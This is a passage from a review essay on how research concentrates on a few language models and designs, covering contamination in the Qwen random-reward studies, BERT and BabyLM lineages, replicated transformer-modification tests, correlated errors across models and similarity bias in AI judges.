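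The experiments on clipping contradict each other. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Clipping could still matter, because random updates tend to cancel out over many steps, while a small push in one direction adds up.

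Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If c of G answers are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers, on average,

damage = c(G − c)/G,

measured in rewards above the group's average. With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this is exactly the advantage that correct rewards would have given those answers. The formula explains why a strong model has less to lose, but not why it improves.

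To show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, Chen and colleagues used a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from R1. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training with random rewards. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and R1 show signs of having been trained on test questions. Another of their examples, QwQ-32B, comes from the Qwen team. Neither model is a clean test of whether the effect occurs in an unrelated family without leaked questions.

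Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide a cleaner example. They trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated school arithmetic. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of training, in a stage with more task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a baseline of 13.5%. The effect was erratic, with four of the eight runs producing most of that gain and the average change ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from this stage.

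Mao and colleagues also trained the earlier and later checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, so something about the later checkpoint itself must have made it easier to improve.

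Qwen2.5 has therefore memorised much of MATH-500, and its score on that benchmark can rise sharply even when training gives it no information about which answers are right. Memorisation contributes to these gains, but random rewards can sometimes improve scores without it. Nobody has established how much of Qwen's gain comes from remembered answers, how much from code, and how much from adjusting to the prompt.

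Errors in the rewards also harm some models more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed. A developer who relied on the Qwen result could badly underestimate the risk for another model.

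Another problem with studies of wrong rewards is that some of the "wrong" answers are right. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the labels that one team built from a model's mistakes were correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the same team reports that training on labels it had verified as wrong damages accuracy.

Researchers chose Qwen partly for its mathematics scores, which may have made them more likely to pick a model trained on leaked test questions. Such leaks raise scores, so choosing by MATH-500 favours models trained on its questions. Qwen also did well on newer problems, so the leak wasn't its only advantage. But the leaked questions that helped make Qwen attractive could also make a method tested on it with MATH-500 look good.

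Having many teams work on one model also helped them find the problem. Yan and colleagues examined a model that Shao's team had trained, and Chen and colleagues reused that team's settings, so they could dispute the explanation without first reproducing a different experiment. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including uninformative rewards as a control. Ettinger and colleagues ran such a control on Olmo 3 and found no gain from random rewards, which suggests that its training data did not contain the test questions. A gain would have been harder to interpret, because OLMo 2 can gain from random rewards on new problems too.

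### BERT and the GLUE leaderboard

Research had earlier concentrated on another leading model, BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) points out that BERT-based models dominated the leaderboards of GLUE and the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, although nobody knew exactly why they did so well. It also finds that switching off some of BERT's attention can raise scores by up to 3.2 points.

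Researchers soon published many studies of BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) reviewed more than 150 of them, covering what knowledge of language and the world BERT contains, where that knowledge is stored and how far the model can be compressed. Such a review is possible only when many people study the same model, so that one team's findings about grammar can be compared with another team's findings about particular layers. Even so, Rogers considered it unclear why BERT worked so well, which made it hard to improve the design in a targeted way.

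Most of today's chatbots predict each token only from the text before it, so findings about how BERT uses later words don't apply to them. Other findings about BERT may apply, but more studies of BERT alone couldn't have shown which ones.

### The BabyLM line of winners

In the BabyLM Challenge, one year's winner shaped the next year's entries. ELC-BERT won both the 10-million-word and the 100-million-word track in 2023. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) describes the runner-up, Boot-BERT. Both were modified versions of LTG-BERT, a BERT-like design that combines several earlier improvements to the transformer, such as extra normalisation and a different way of representing word positions in attention. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) attributes much of their success to this shared design.

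The BabyLM Challenge organisers made LTG-BERT an official baseline for 2024. They chose it over the winner, ELC-BERT, because later work had reached similar scores without ELC-BERT's changes, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Those changes had apparently mattered less than the LTG-BERT design they modified. A second baseline, BabyLlama, also came from a winning entry.

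GPT-BERT, another descendant of LTG-BERT, won both tracks in 2024. It is trained both to fill gaps in text and to predict the next token. *GPT or BERT* (2024) reports that the model clearly beat the official baselines, but cautions that this may be mostly because the baselines had less training. GPT-BERT became the standard to beat in 2025 and, according to the call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), again in 2026.

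*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that entries beat the baselines on the 10-million-word track and on a track where models learn from a teacher model, but none did on the 100-million-word track. The 10-million-word winner for language tasks changed which words the model had to fill in as training went on. It scored 71.4 on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, compared with 70.4 for GPT-BERT. In *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), its developers report that a model they had spoiled by a training mistake got a higher overall score than the models they submitted, so a win under this scoring formula is weak evidence that a design learns language better.

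Later entries tried new ideas, but mostly within the transformer. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) builds on GPT and DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) with models that learn how to split words into pieces. In the first Chinese version of the contest, 13 of 18 entries used BERT-like designs and the rest used GPT-2 (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026).

The early contests did not compare LTG-BERT with other architectures that had been given as many training passes and tuned as carefully. Every LTG-BERT model in the first contest made many passes over its training text, so its success could have been due to long training as well as to its design. Teams in a contest have little reason to train and tune a design that thoroughly if they expect it to lose.

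The contest's rankings also influence which models other researchers study. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tests whether entries from 2024 learned certain idioms and sentence patterns. Choosing by score alone would have meant studying four LTG-BERT-style models on the larger track, so the paper replaced one with a slightly weaker RoBERTa. It also left out models that read only from left to right, because its method needs the words on both sides of a given word.

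### Models chosen for their records

Researchers also choose models for reasons other than rank. Pythia, a family that the non-profit group EleutherAI released in 2023, scores far below current models, but it comes in many sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training and, for some sizes, several random seeds. The training data for both Pythia and OLMo is public. Mao and colleagues needed OLMo's checkpoints to find out when random rewards start to help.

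Pythia includes models trained with different random seeds, which helps researchers distinguish properties of a model's design from chance results of a single run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how models identify which meaning of an ambiguous word fits its context. Across the seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this ability developed in much the same way, but the attention heads most responsible for it appeared in different layers. Researchers who looked at only one seed could have mistaken the position of those heads for a general property of the model.

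Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) complain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers often don't justify their choice of model. Researchers can use any model, open or closed, to prove that something is possible, but to explain why a model behaves as it does, they usually need its weights, and sometimes its data or training code. Closed models can also change or disappear. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.

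A model with an open record can still be atypical. If most studies of how abilities develop use Pythia and OLMo, a quirk in their training text could mislead researchers in that field, just as Qwen's leaked questions misled researchers in another. But outsiders can search the training text of both families for the cause.

### What a replication across families must vary

Repeating an experiment on more models helps little if the models are closely related. Suppose that an effect varies between families with a standard deviation of B, and between models of the same family with a standard deviation of W. If researchers test n models from each of F families, the standard error of the average effect is

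√(B²/F + W²/(F × n)).

If the standard deviation is 10 points between families (B) and 5 points within a family (W), testing ten models from one family gives a standard error of 10.1 points. Testing two models from each of five families takes the same number of experiments and gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Adding more models from a single family, such as Qwen, could not bring the error below 10 points.

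Families also have to be independent in the respect that matters. A Llama trained on another company's answers may have picked up that company's leaked questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists training text, training objective, architecture and scale as reasons why a finding may not carry over from one model to another. For the Qwen dispute, a good replication would vary at least the following:

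- **Training text.** The families should come from different developers and should not have learned from each other's outputs.
- **Test questions.** Each model should face both old questions and new ones of the same kind and difficulty. A gain on the old ones alone would point to memory.
- **Rewards.** Each model should get correct and random rewards, so that researchers can subtract the gain that needs no information.
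- **Prompts.** Each model should start from the prompt that suits it best, or training may only repair a bad one.
- **Random seeds.** Mao and colleagues got a large gain in half of their runs and little in the others, so a single run per model could have supported either conclusion.

The method probably works in general if correct rewards beat random ones on new questions in every model family. If this happens only with Qwen, the method depends on something Qwen learned earlier.

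Researchers who follow up on studies of models' internal workings must also decide what counts as the same result. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a mechanism found in one model should appear in another. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines how two Gemma models and one Qwen model follow instructions of the form "if this is true, answer that". All three checked the condition at a similar relative depth in the network, but the layer where the answer emerged differed. In the larger Gemma model, that layer also depended on the language of the prompt. The general claim that models check the condition partway through therefore replicates, but a claim about the specific layer where the answer appears does not.

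Qwen, Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Pythia are all transformers trained to predict the next token. Agreement among their results can rule out a quirk of one developer's data as the cause, but it can't show that a different kind of network would behave the same way.

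## Surviving designs compared with alternatives and with one another

Most language models in wide use are transformers with nearly the same parts. Developers may have kept those parts because the alternatives did worse, or they may have copied a design that worked and seldom tried anything else. Either way, these models might share the same weaknesses.

### Design differences among 92 open models

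In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared 92 existing open-weight base models, all transformers from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion weights. They recorded each model's architecture and training text, then predicted its benchmark scores with a regression method that combines many decision trees. One version used only the numbers of weights and training tokens. The other could also use details such as the share of program code in the training text, the type of normalisation and how the network represents word positions.

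The extra details reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 points. Most of the influential details concerned the training text or the size of the network. For example, models whose training text was more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on several tests of ordinary language. Other features of the architecture had only minor effects.

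Published results can exaggerate even minor effects, because noisy estimates are more likely to look large and attract attention. Liu and colleagues corrected for this as follows:

1. For one design feature, estimate how much higher the models that have it score than the others, after allowing for their size and amount of training text. Do this separately for about six benchmarks.
2. Fit a line through these estimates: estimated effect = corrected effect + b × standard error. (For some features, they used the square of the standard error.)
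3. Report the corrected effect, which is what the line predicts for a perfectly precise estimate.

Three features that are now common kept a small advantage:

- **Rotary position embeddings**, which encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, added 1.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.2).
- **RMS normalisation**, a simpler variant of the usual normalisation, added 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.8).
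- **Grouped-query attention**, in which several attention heads share some of their values to save memory, added 3.4 points (0.6 to 6.3).

The surviving options are therefore associated with slightly higher scores but may not cause them. Newer models tend to have all three features and better training text, and the correction accounted only for the amount of text. Developers use grouped-query attention mainly to make models run more efficiently, so its large apparent benefit probably comes from the quality of the recent models that use it. The intervals are probably too narrow, since the estimates for different benchmarks come from the same models.

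Liu and colleagues also name a bias they cannot correct, which is that some variants are missing from every record because nobody trained them or nobody reported the result. This is a serious problem for a study of selection, because design looks unimportant when only good designs are chosen. Suppose the quality of all possible designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and developers keep the best 1%. The standard deviation among the surviving designs is only 3.1 points, so a study of them would find that design matters little, even though design determined which ones survived.

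### What 935 ablations show

Ablations cover some of the missing variants, because they compare a finished design with versions that nobody meant to release. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, compiled 935 of them from 161 papers on language, images, sound and other subjects. For each one, Spiro calculated

effect = (score after the change − original score) / |original score|.

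Removing a whole component hurt performance in 68% of 568 experiments, made little difference in 19% and helped in 13%. Of 213 smaller changes, such as different settings, 51% hurt performance and 32% made little difference.

Spiro compares these effects with those of mutations in viruses, yeast, flies and other organisms, where only 1–6% of mutations are beneficial. The two distributions have similar shapes, with a long tail of very harmful changes. Spiro concludes that both kinds of evolution follow the same statistical laws, and that the higher share of helpful changes in AI measures the advantage of engineers over blind mutation.

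A simpler explanation for the high share of harmful removals is that ablations start from finished models. Developers tuned these models' settings with every component in place and usually kept a component because it had helped, so removing one should do harm even if an untried component would have worked much better. Spiro considers a similar objection, that removing parts from an aircraft or a computer program might produce the same pattern, and concedes that it could explain the shape of the distribution.

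Results for Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, also fit the simpler explanation. All 23 removals of major Mamba components hurt performance, although Spiro expected young designs to tolerate more changes because they have been through less selection. Spiro suggests that Mamba's core is already highly optimised. But if a young design can have the highest share of harmful removals, that share is a poor measure of past selection.

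The figure of 13% for helpful removals is also uncertain. Spiro collected 140 of the 935 ablations by hand, and none of those removals helped. Claude extracted the other 795 from papers, and 15.3% of those changes helped. Spiro attributes the difference to the extracted set including substitutions as well as removals. But the 13% refers to removals alone, so substitutions can't account for it. Extraction errors might explain it, as might chance, because removing a useless component will often raise a score slightly in a single run.

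The biological evidence is weaker still. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only a virus and a bacterial enzyme, and generated artificial data for the other organisms from published summaries. Spiro also rescaled every distribution to the same average and spread before comparing their shapes. The fruit fly was the closest match, although only 52% of its mutations are harmful. The parameter describing how harmful effects divide between mild and severe is 0.65 for AI, just outside the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but Spiro describes it as within that range.

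The ablations are good evidence that most components of published designs contribute to the designs' scores, but they can't show whether those designs are better than the ones developers passed over.

### Transformer changes that did not catch on

To compare neglected designs with the standard one, researchers have to train them under the same conditions. Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google did this for more than 40 published changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their standard model had 223 million weights, and where possible they roughly matched the modified models to it in either number of weights or amount of computation. Most of the changes brought no real improvement, although the original papers had reported gains.

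Two of the changes that helped in this independent test later became standard. SwiGLU, a different function for transforming values within a layer, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMS normalisation lowered it to 1.821 and made training about 5% faster. Most of the other successful changes made the model larger or slower, or came from people who used the same software as Narang and colleagues. The second group suggests that whether a change helps can depend on details of the code around it. To check their own code, Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new version was correct.

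Nearly all the variants had the same training settings, which may have favoured the standard design. Narang and colleagues examined this using the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. The best of 25 other configurations lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap to the standard model, which had a loss of 2.182 at the same point in training. But the improvement came partly from cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed much of what made the design different.

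Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. (They count 20, including the unmodified baseline.) The baseline had 1.2 billion weights and the combination of parts found in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, including rotary positions, RMS normalisation, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention. Every variant trained on the same 23 billion tokens. The baseline averaged 48.3% on 12 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points between three random seeds. Zhao and colleagues then retrained some of the variants with 3 billion weights. These are some of the results:

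| Variant | What changes | Difference at 1.2 billion weights (points) | Difference at 3 billion weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | attention ignores tokens with below-average weight | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | normalisation comes at different points in different parts of a layer | +0.7 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | attention normalises the vectors it compares | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | as above, with a close relative of SwiGLU | +0.3 | +1.7 |
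| Attention residuals | a layer draws on all earlier layers through attention | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| Sigmoid attention | attention weights no longer have to add up to 1 | −16.1 | −18.0 |

If researchers test 19 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one will appear to work. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold. At 1.2 billion weights, five changes were clearly harmful and only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, were clearly helpful. HybridNorm then failed to train at the larger size with all three random seeds.

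Even those two successes are doubtful, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. HybridNorm had only one run at the smaller size. Given the uncertainty in the noise estimate, a change with no effect would differ from the baseline by as much as HybridNorm did about 11% of the time. Softpick had three runs, and Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0053 for its lead, but correcting for 19 tests raises this to 0.10. The largest losses are far too big for this uncertainty to matter.

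At 3 billion weights, all seven promising variants that Zhao and colleagues trained to completion beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The baseline ran only once at that size, so a single unlucky run could have made all seven look better. This makes the result weaker evidence that the standard design can be improved than it first appears.

The results for sigmoid attention also show how the choice of score affects which designs survive. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. A contest that ranks models by loss, like the NanoGPT speedrun, would have recorded only the small increase in loss.

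These tests suggest that the standard transformer is better than many published changes to it and close to the best of them. But like Narang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues used one set of training settings for every design, and those settings suit the baseline. A useful change that needs different settings could therefore have failed their tests. Zhao and colleagues also left out part of the original method when they tested hyper-connections, one of the rejected designs.

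### Comparisons with equal tuning

Earlier papers had claimed that various optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned each of ten optimisers separately and found that many of these speedups shrank once AdamW was well tuned too. They also found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks in larger models.

Wen and colleagues attribute the exaggerated claims partly to unequal tuning. The best settings for one optimiser can be poor for another, so using the same settings for all of them can favour some over others. The same may be true of architectures. Zhao and colleagues object that tuning each change separately would make the comparison less controlled, and that a useful change should work with ordinary settings. Their method is reasonable for a developer who wants an easy improvement to an existing model, but to find out whether selection has discarded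 good designs, researchers need to give each design its own best settings.

AdamW remained dominant for years although faster optimisers existed, so in this case selection kept a method that was good but not the best. The alternatives were only slightly faster, at least at the model sizes that Wen and colleagues tested.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues included state-space models such as Mamba, which are among the designs least like the standard transformer. Like the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid, a state-space model keeps a running summary of the text. Its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, but it can lose details.

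Olmo Hybrid's small lead over Olmo 3 in mathematics and code was no larger than the differences that Heineman and colleagues found between late checkpoints of a single run. The near-tie still shows that a design with much less attention can perform about as well as a leading transformer. It doesn't show how a pure state-space model would do, or which of the three designs would perform best if researchers tuned them equally and trained them on the same text at several sizes.

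### Designs that suit the hardware

A design can also survive because it runs well on the computers people have. The title of Hooker (2020), *The Hardware Lottery*, refers to cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Hooker argues that this has delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures.

Narang and colleagues tested product key memory, which adds a large store of values to a network but looks up only a few of them for each token. It lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.798 but slowed training from 3.50 steps per second to 0.25. In principle, the method needs only slightly more computation than a standard transformer, and Narang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to an inefficient implementation. A team that compared designs by training time would therefore have rejected it because of the software.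 However, the lower loss may not be due to the method itself, since the model also had nearly twice as many weights.

Speed alone wasn't enough for a design to succeed. Lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with a simpler operation on nearby tokens, ran 16% faster than the standard model but had a higher loss, at 1.989.

Because faster training also tends to raise scores, hardware and benchmarks often favour the same designs. Researchers could separate the two influences by comparing designs twice, once with the same training text and once with the same training time. A design that wins only when time is equal wins because it trains faster. Zhao and colleagues trained their variants on the same text, and the computation per step differed by at most 0.13%, so slow hardware can't explain why the failed changes scored poorly.

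Hooker also warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try unusual ideas. A design that succeeds early can therefore influence the next generation of hardware, which gives it a further advantage over rivals.

### Mistakes that models share

If developers have narrowed the range of designs, the surviving models may also behave alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used wrong answers because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

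"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" used the results of 349 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 71 from HELM to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among those options at random. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

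Random choice is a low baseline for this comparison because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose 70% of the models that get a question wrong choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the last. Two unrelated models would then agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of their shared errors. Most of the agreement on HELM could therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models.

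On the Open LLM Leaderboard, agreement between two models was 6.6 points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with each other. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 5.0 points more agreement on that leaderboard and 13.5 more on HELM.

Errors in the answer keys could contribute to this trend. When the official answer is wrong, two good models may agree on the right one and both be marked wrong. As models improve, they make fewer genuine errors, and faulty questions account for a larger share of the errors recorded against them.

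Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of using several models as a safeguard. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some agreement is desirable, because employers should all reject people who clearly can't do the job, but part of it may come from errors the models share.

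### A measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, which compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with k options,

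expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If both averages are 0.7 and there are four options, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would give a CAPA of 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. Two models that agree only as often as their accuracy predicts get 0.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, CAPA was higher for more accurate models. CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

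They also tested whether a different architecture makes a model's mistakes more distinctive. Falcon3, a family from the United Arab Emirates, includes both a transformer and a Mamba model with 7 billion weights. Goel and colleagues compared the two with each other and with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy:

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
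| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. In support of this, the two Falcon base models resemble each other more than either resembles Llama or Mistral. But the Falcon transformer is at least twice as similar to Llama and Mistral as Falcon Mamba is, both before and after instruction tuning, so architecture may also have a considerable effect. Because the test included only one Mamba family, the gap could also come from something else in how the two Falcon models were made.

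### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for originality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. For the main analysis, they collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from 25 models. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical.

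Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. When they measured pairs of answers with different ideas, 20–32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

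Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They confirm that these answers are concentrated, finding a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of a set of answers from the original project. But changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a model's default answers don't show everything it can produce.

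Jiang and colleagues had no comparable answers from people, so they could not tell whether people would also think of rivers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared language models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

### AI judges can select for similarity

Shared mistakes can also affect selection, because some benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge up to 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explained much of this relationship, but after controlling for it, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

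A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of a much larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so a developer who relied on this judge would have chosen the weaker model.

This is probably because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key. Models that resembled the judge gained an unfair advantage, and models more accurate than the judge got too little credit. If many developers select models with the same judge, their models could become more alike even without sharing data or code, though neither study shows that this has happened.

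### Why surviving models resemble one another

Common ancestry explains the closest matches. On HELM, a Llama vision model and the text-only model it builds on chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Models with the same architecture on the Open LLM Leaderboard are often built on the same base model, so the 7.6 points that Kim and colleagues attribute to architecture may partly reflect inherited weights.

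A model's ancestry can be hard to trace. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Models trained separately would be very unlikely to agree so closely, but the scores aren't enough to tell what these two have in common.

Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, and more accurate models still made more similar mistakes. Restricting the comparison this way removes most of the effect of shared ancestry but not the effect of copied outputs, since a company can train its model on answers from a rival's. The Falcon results suggest that fine-tuning has a large effect. The Falcon transformer's similarity to Llama rose from 0.042 in the base version to 0.173 in the instruction-tuned version. Both versions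 had the same architecture, so selection among architectures can't explain the increase. Similar instruction data could explain it, whether the developers used the same public collections or answers from the same chatbot.

Base models from different developers also share some mistakes, probably because they learn from much of the same web text. Selection may also contribute. The Olmo 3 team used benchmark results from small trial models to choose its training text, and teams that choose by the same benchmarks are likely to end up with similar text.

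To isolate the effect of selecting architectures, researchers would need to compare the mistakes of surviving and rejected designs that learned from the same text. Leaderboards contain few rejected designs, so neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues could do this. Zhao and colleagues' models would be a good starting point, because they include both kinds and none learned from another model in the set. If the variants closest to the standard design shared more mistakes than equally accurate variants further from it, that would be evidence that selecting architectures has made models more alike.

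## Experiments with learners that were not selected

Even the rejected designs in published comparisons were selected, because somebody thought they were worth trying. Chemla and Nefdt suggest drawing learners at random, which would avoid this problem. But researchers would have to choose how probable each learner should be, since mathematics doesn't determine this, and the result can depend on their choice.

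### No natural way to draw a learner

An even spread of a neural network's weights doesn't produce an even spread of functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compares this with picking a random point in a circular disc. If every equal area has the same chance, the point lands within half the radius of the centre 25% of the time. If someone instead picks a direction and a distance, each uniformly, it lands there 50% of the time. The weights are like coordinates for the function that the network computes.

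Researchers gave untrained networks random weights and measured how complicated the resulting functions were, for example by how much the outputs could be compressed. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the computed functions became much more complicated as depth and weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler, as did layer normalisation.

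The study covers seven activation functions, and four of them (ReLU and three close relatives) keep these random networks fairly simple. If each function has an equal chance of being used, 57% of the networks will have this bias towards simplicity. If these four count as one type and each type has an equal chance, the share is 25%. A third method, drawing arbitrary curves by picking 50 heights at random and joining them with straight lines, would hardly ever produce anything like ReLU. All three methods are reasonable, but only the first implies that most learners prefer simple functions.

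Sampling evenly from functions instead of weights doesn't produce a useful learner. Teney and colleagues built a network whose random versions contain all frequencies equally, and its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was useless in practice, much as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

These results also strengthen the case that selection shaped today's learners. Futrell and Mahowald suspect that gradient descent produces the preference for simple hypotheses, but Teney and colleagues found such a preference in untrained networks, and it depended on particular components. An untrained GPT-2 produced fairly simple sequences, and changing its activation function could make them more complicated. Teney and colleagues suggest that these components became popular through researchers' collective search for designs that work on real data. They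 did not test this explanation, and ReLU also spread because it makes deep networks easier to train.

### Guessing weights until they fit

Most experiments with random draws keep the architecture fixed and draw only the weights. The usual procedure, guess-and-check, works as follows:

1. Draw all the weights at random from a chosen distribution.
2. Check whether the network fits the training data, for example by labelling every training image correctly.
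3. If it doesn't, discard the weights and draw again.
4. Test the first network that fits on new data.

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which predicts that this network will usually do well. It holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of weight space than those that don't. If so, good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, and gradient descent is mostly a faster way to find a typical solution.

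Guess-and-check is extremely slow, so experiments use tiny training sets. A network that labelled images by tossing a coin would get all 16 images in a set right once in 65,536 draws on average, and all 32 in a set twice that size once in 4.3 billion.

Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent labelled 83.6% of new images correctly and guess-and-check 82.8%. But those weights were so large that gradient descent practically stopped once it had fitted the 16 images. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check stayed about the same, because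 rescaling a layer of such a network doesn't change which answer it gives.

Guess-and-check still did much better than the 50% expected by chance. In this experiment, the architecture alone accounted for about 70% of the improvement over chance, and properly initialised gradient descent added the rest.

### Width, depth and the amount of data

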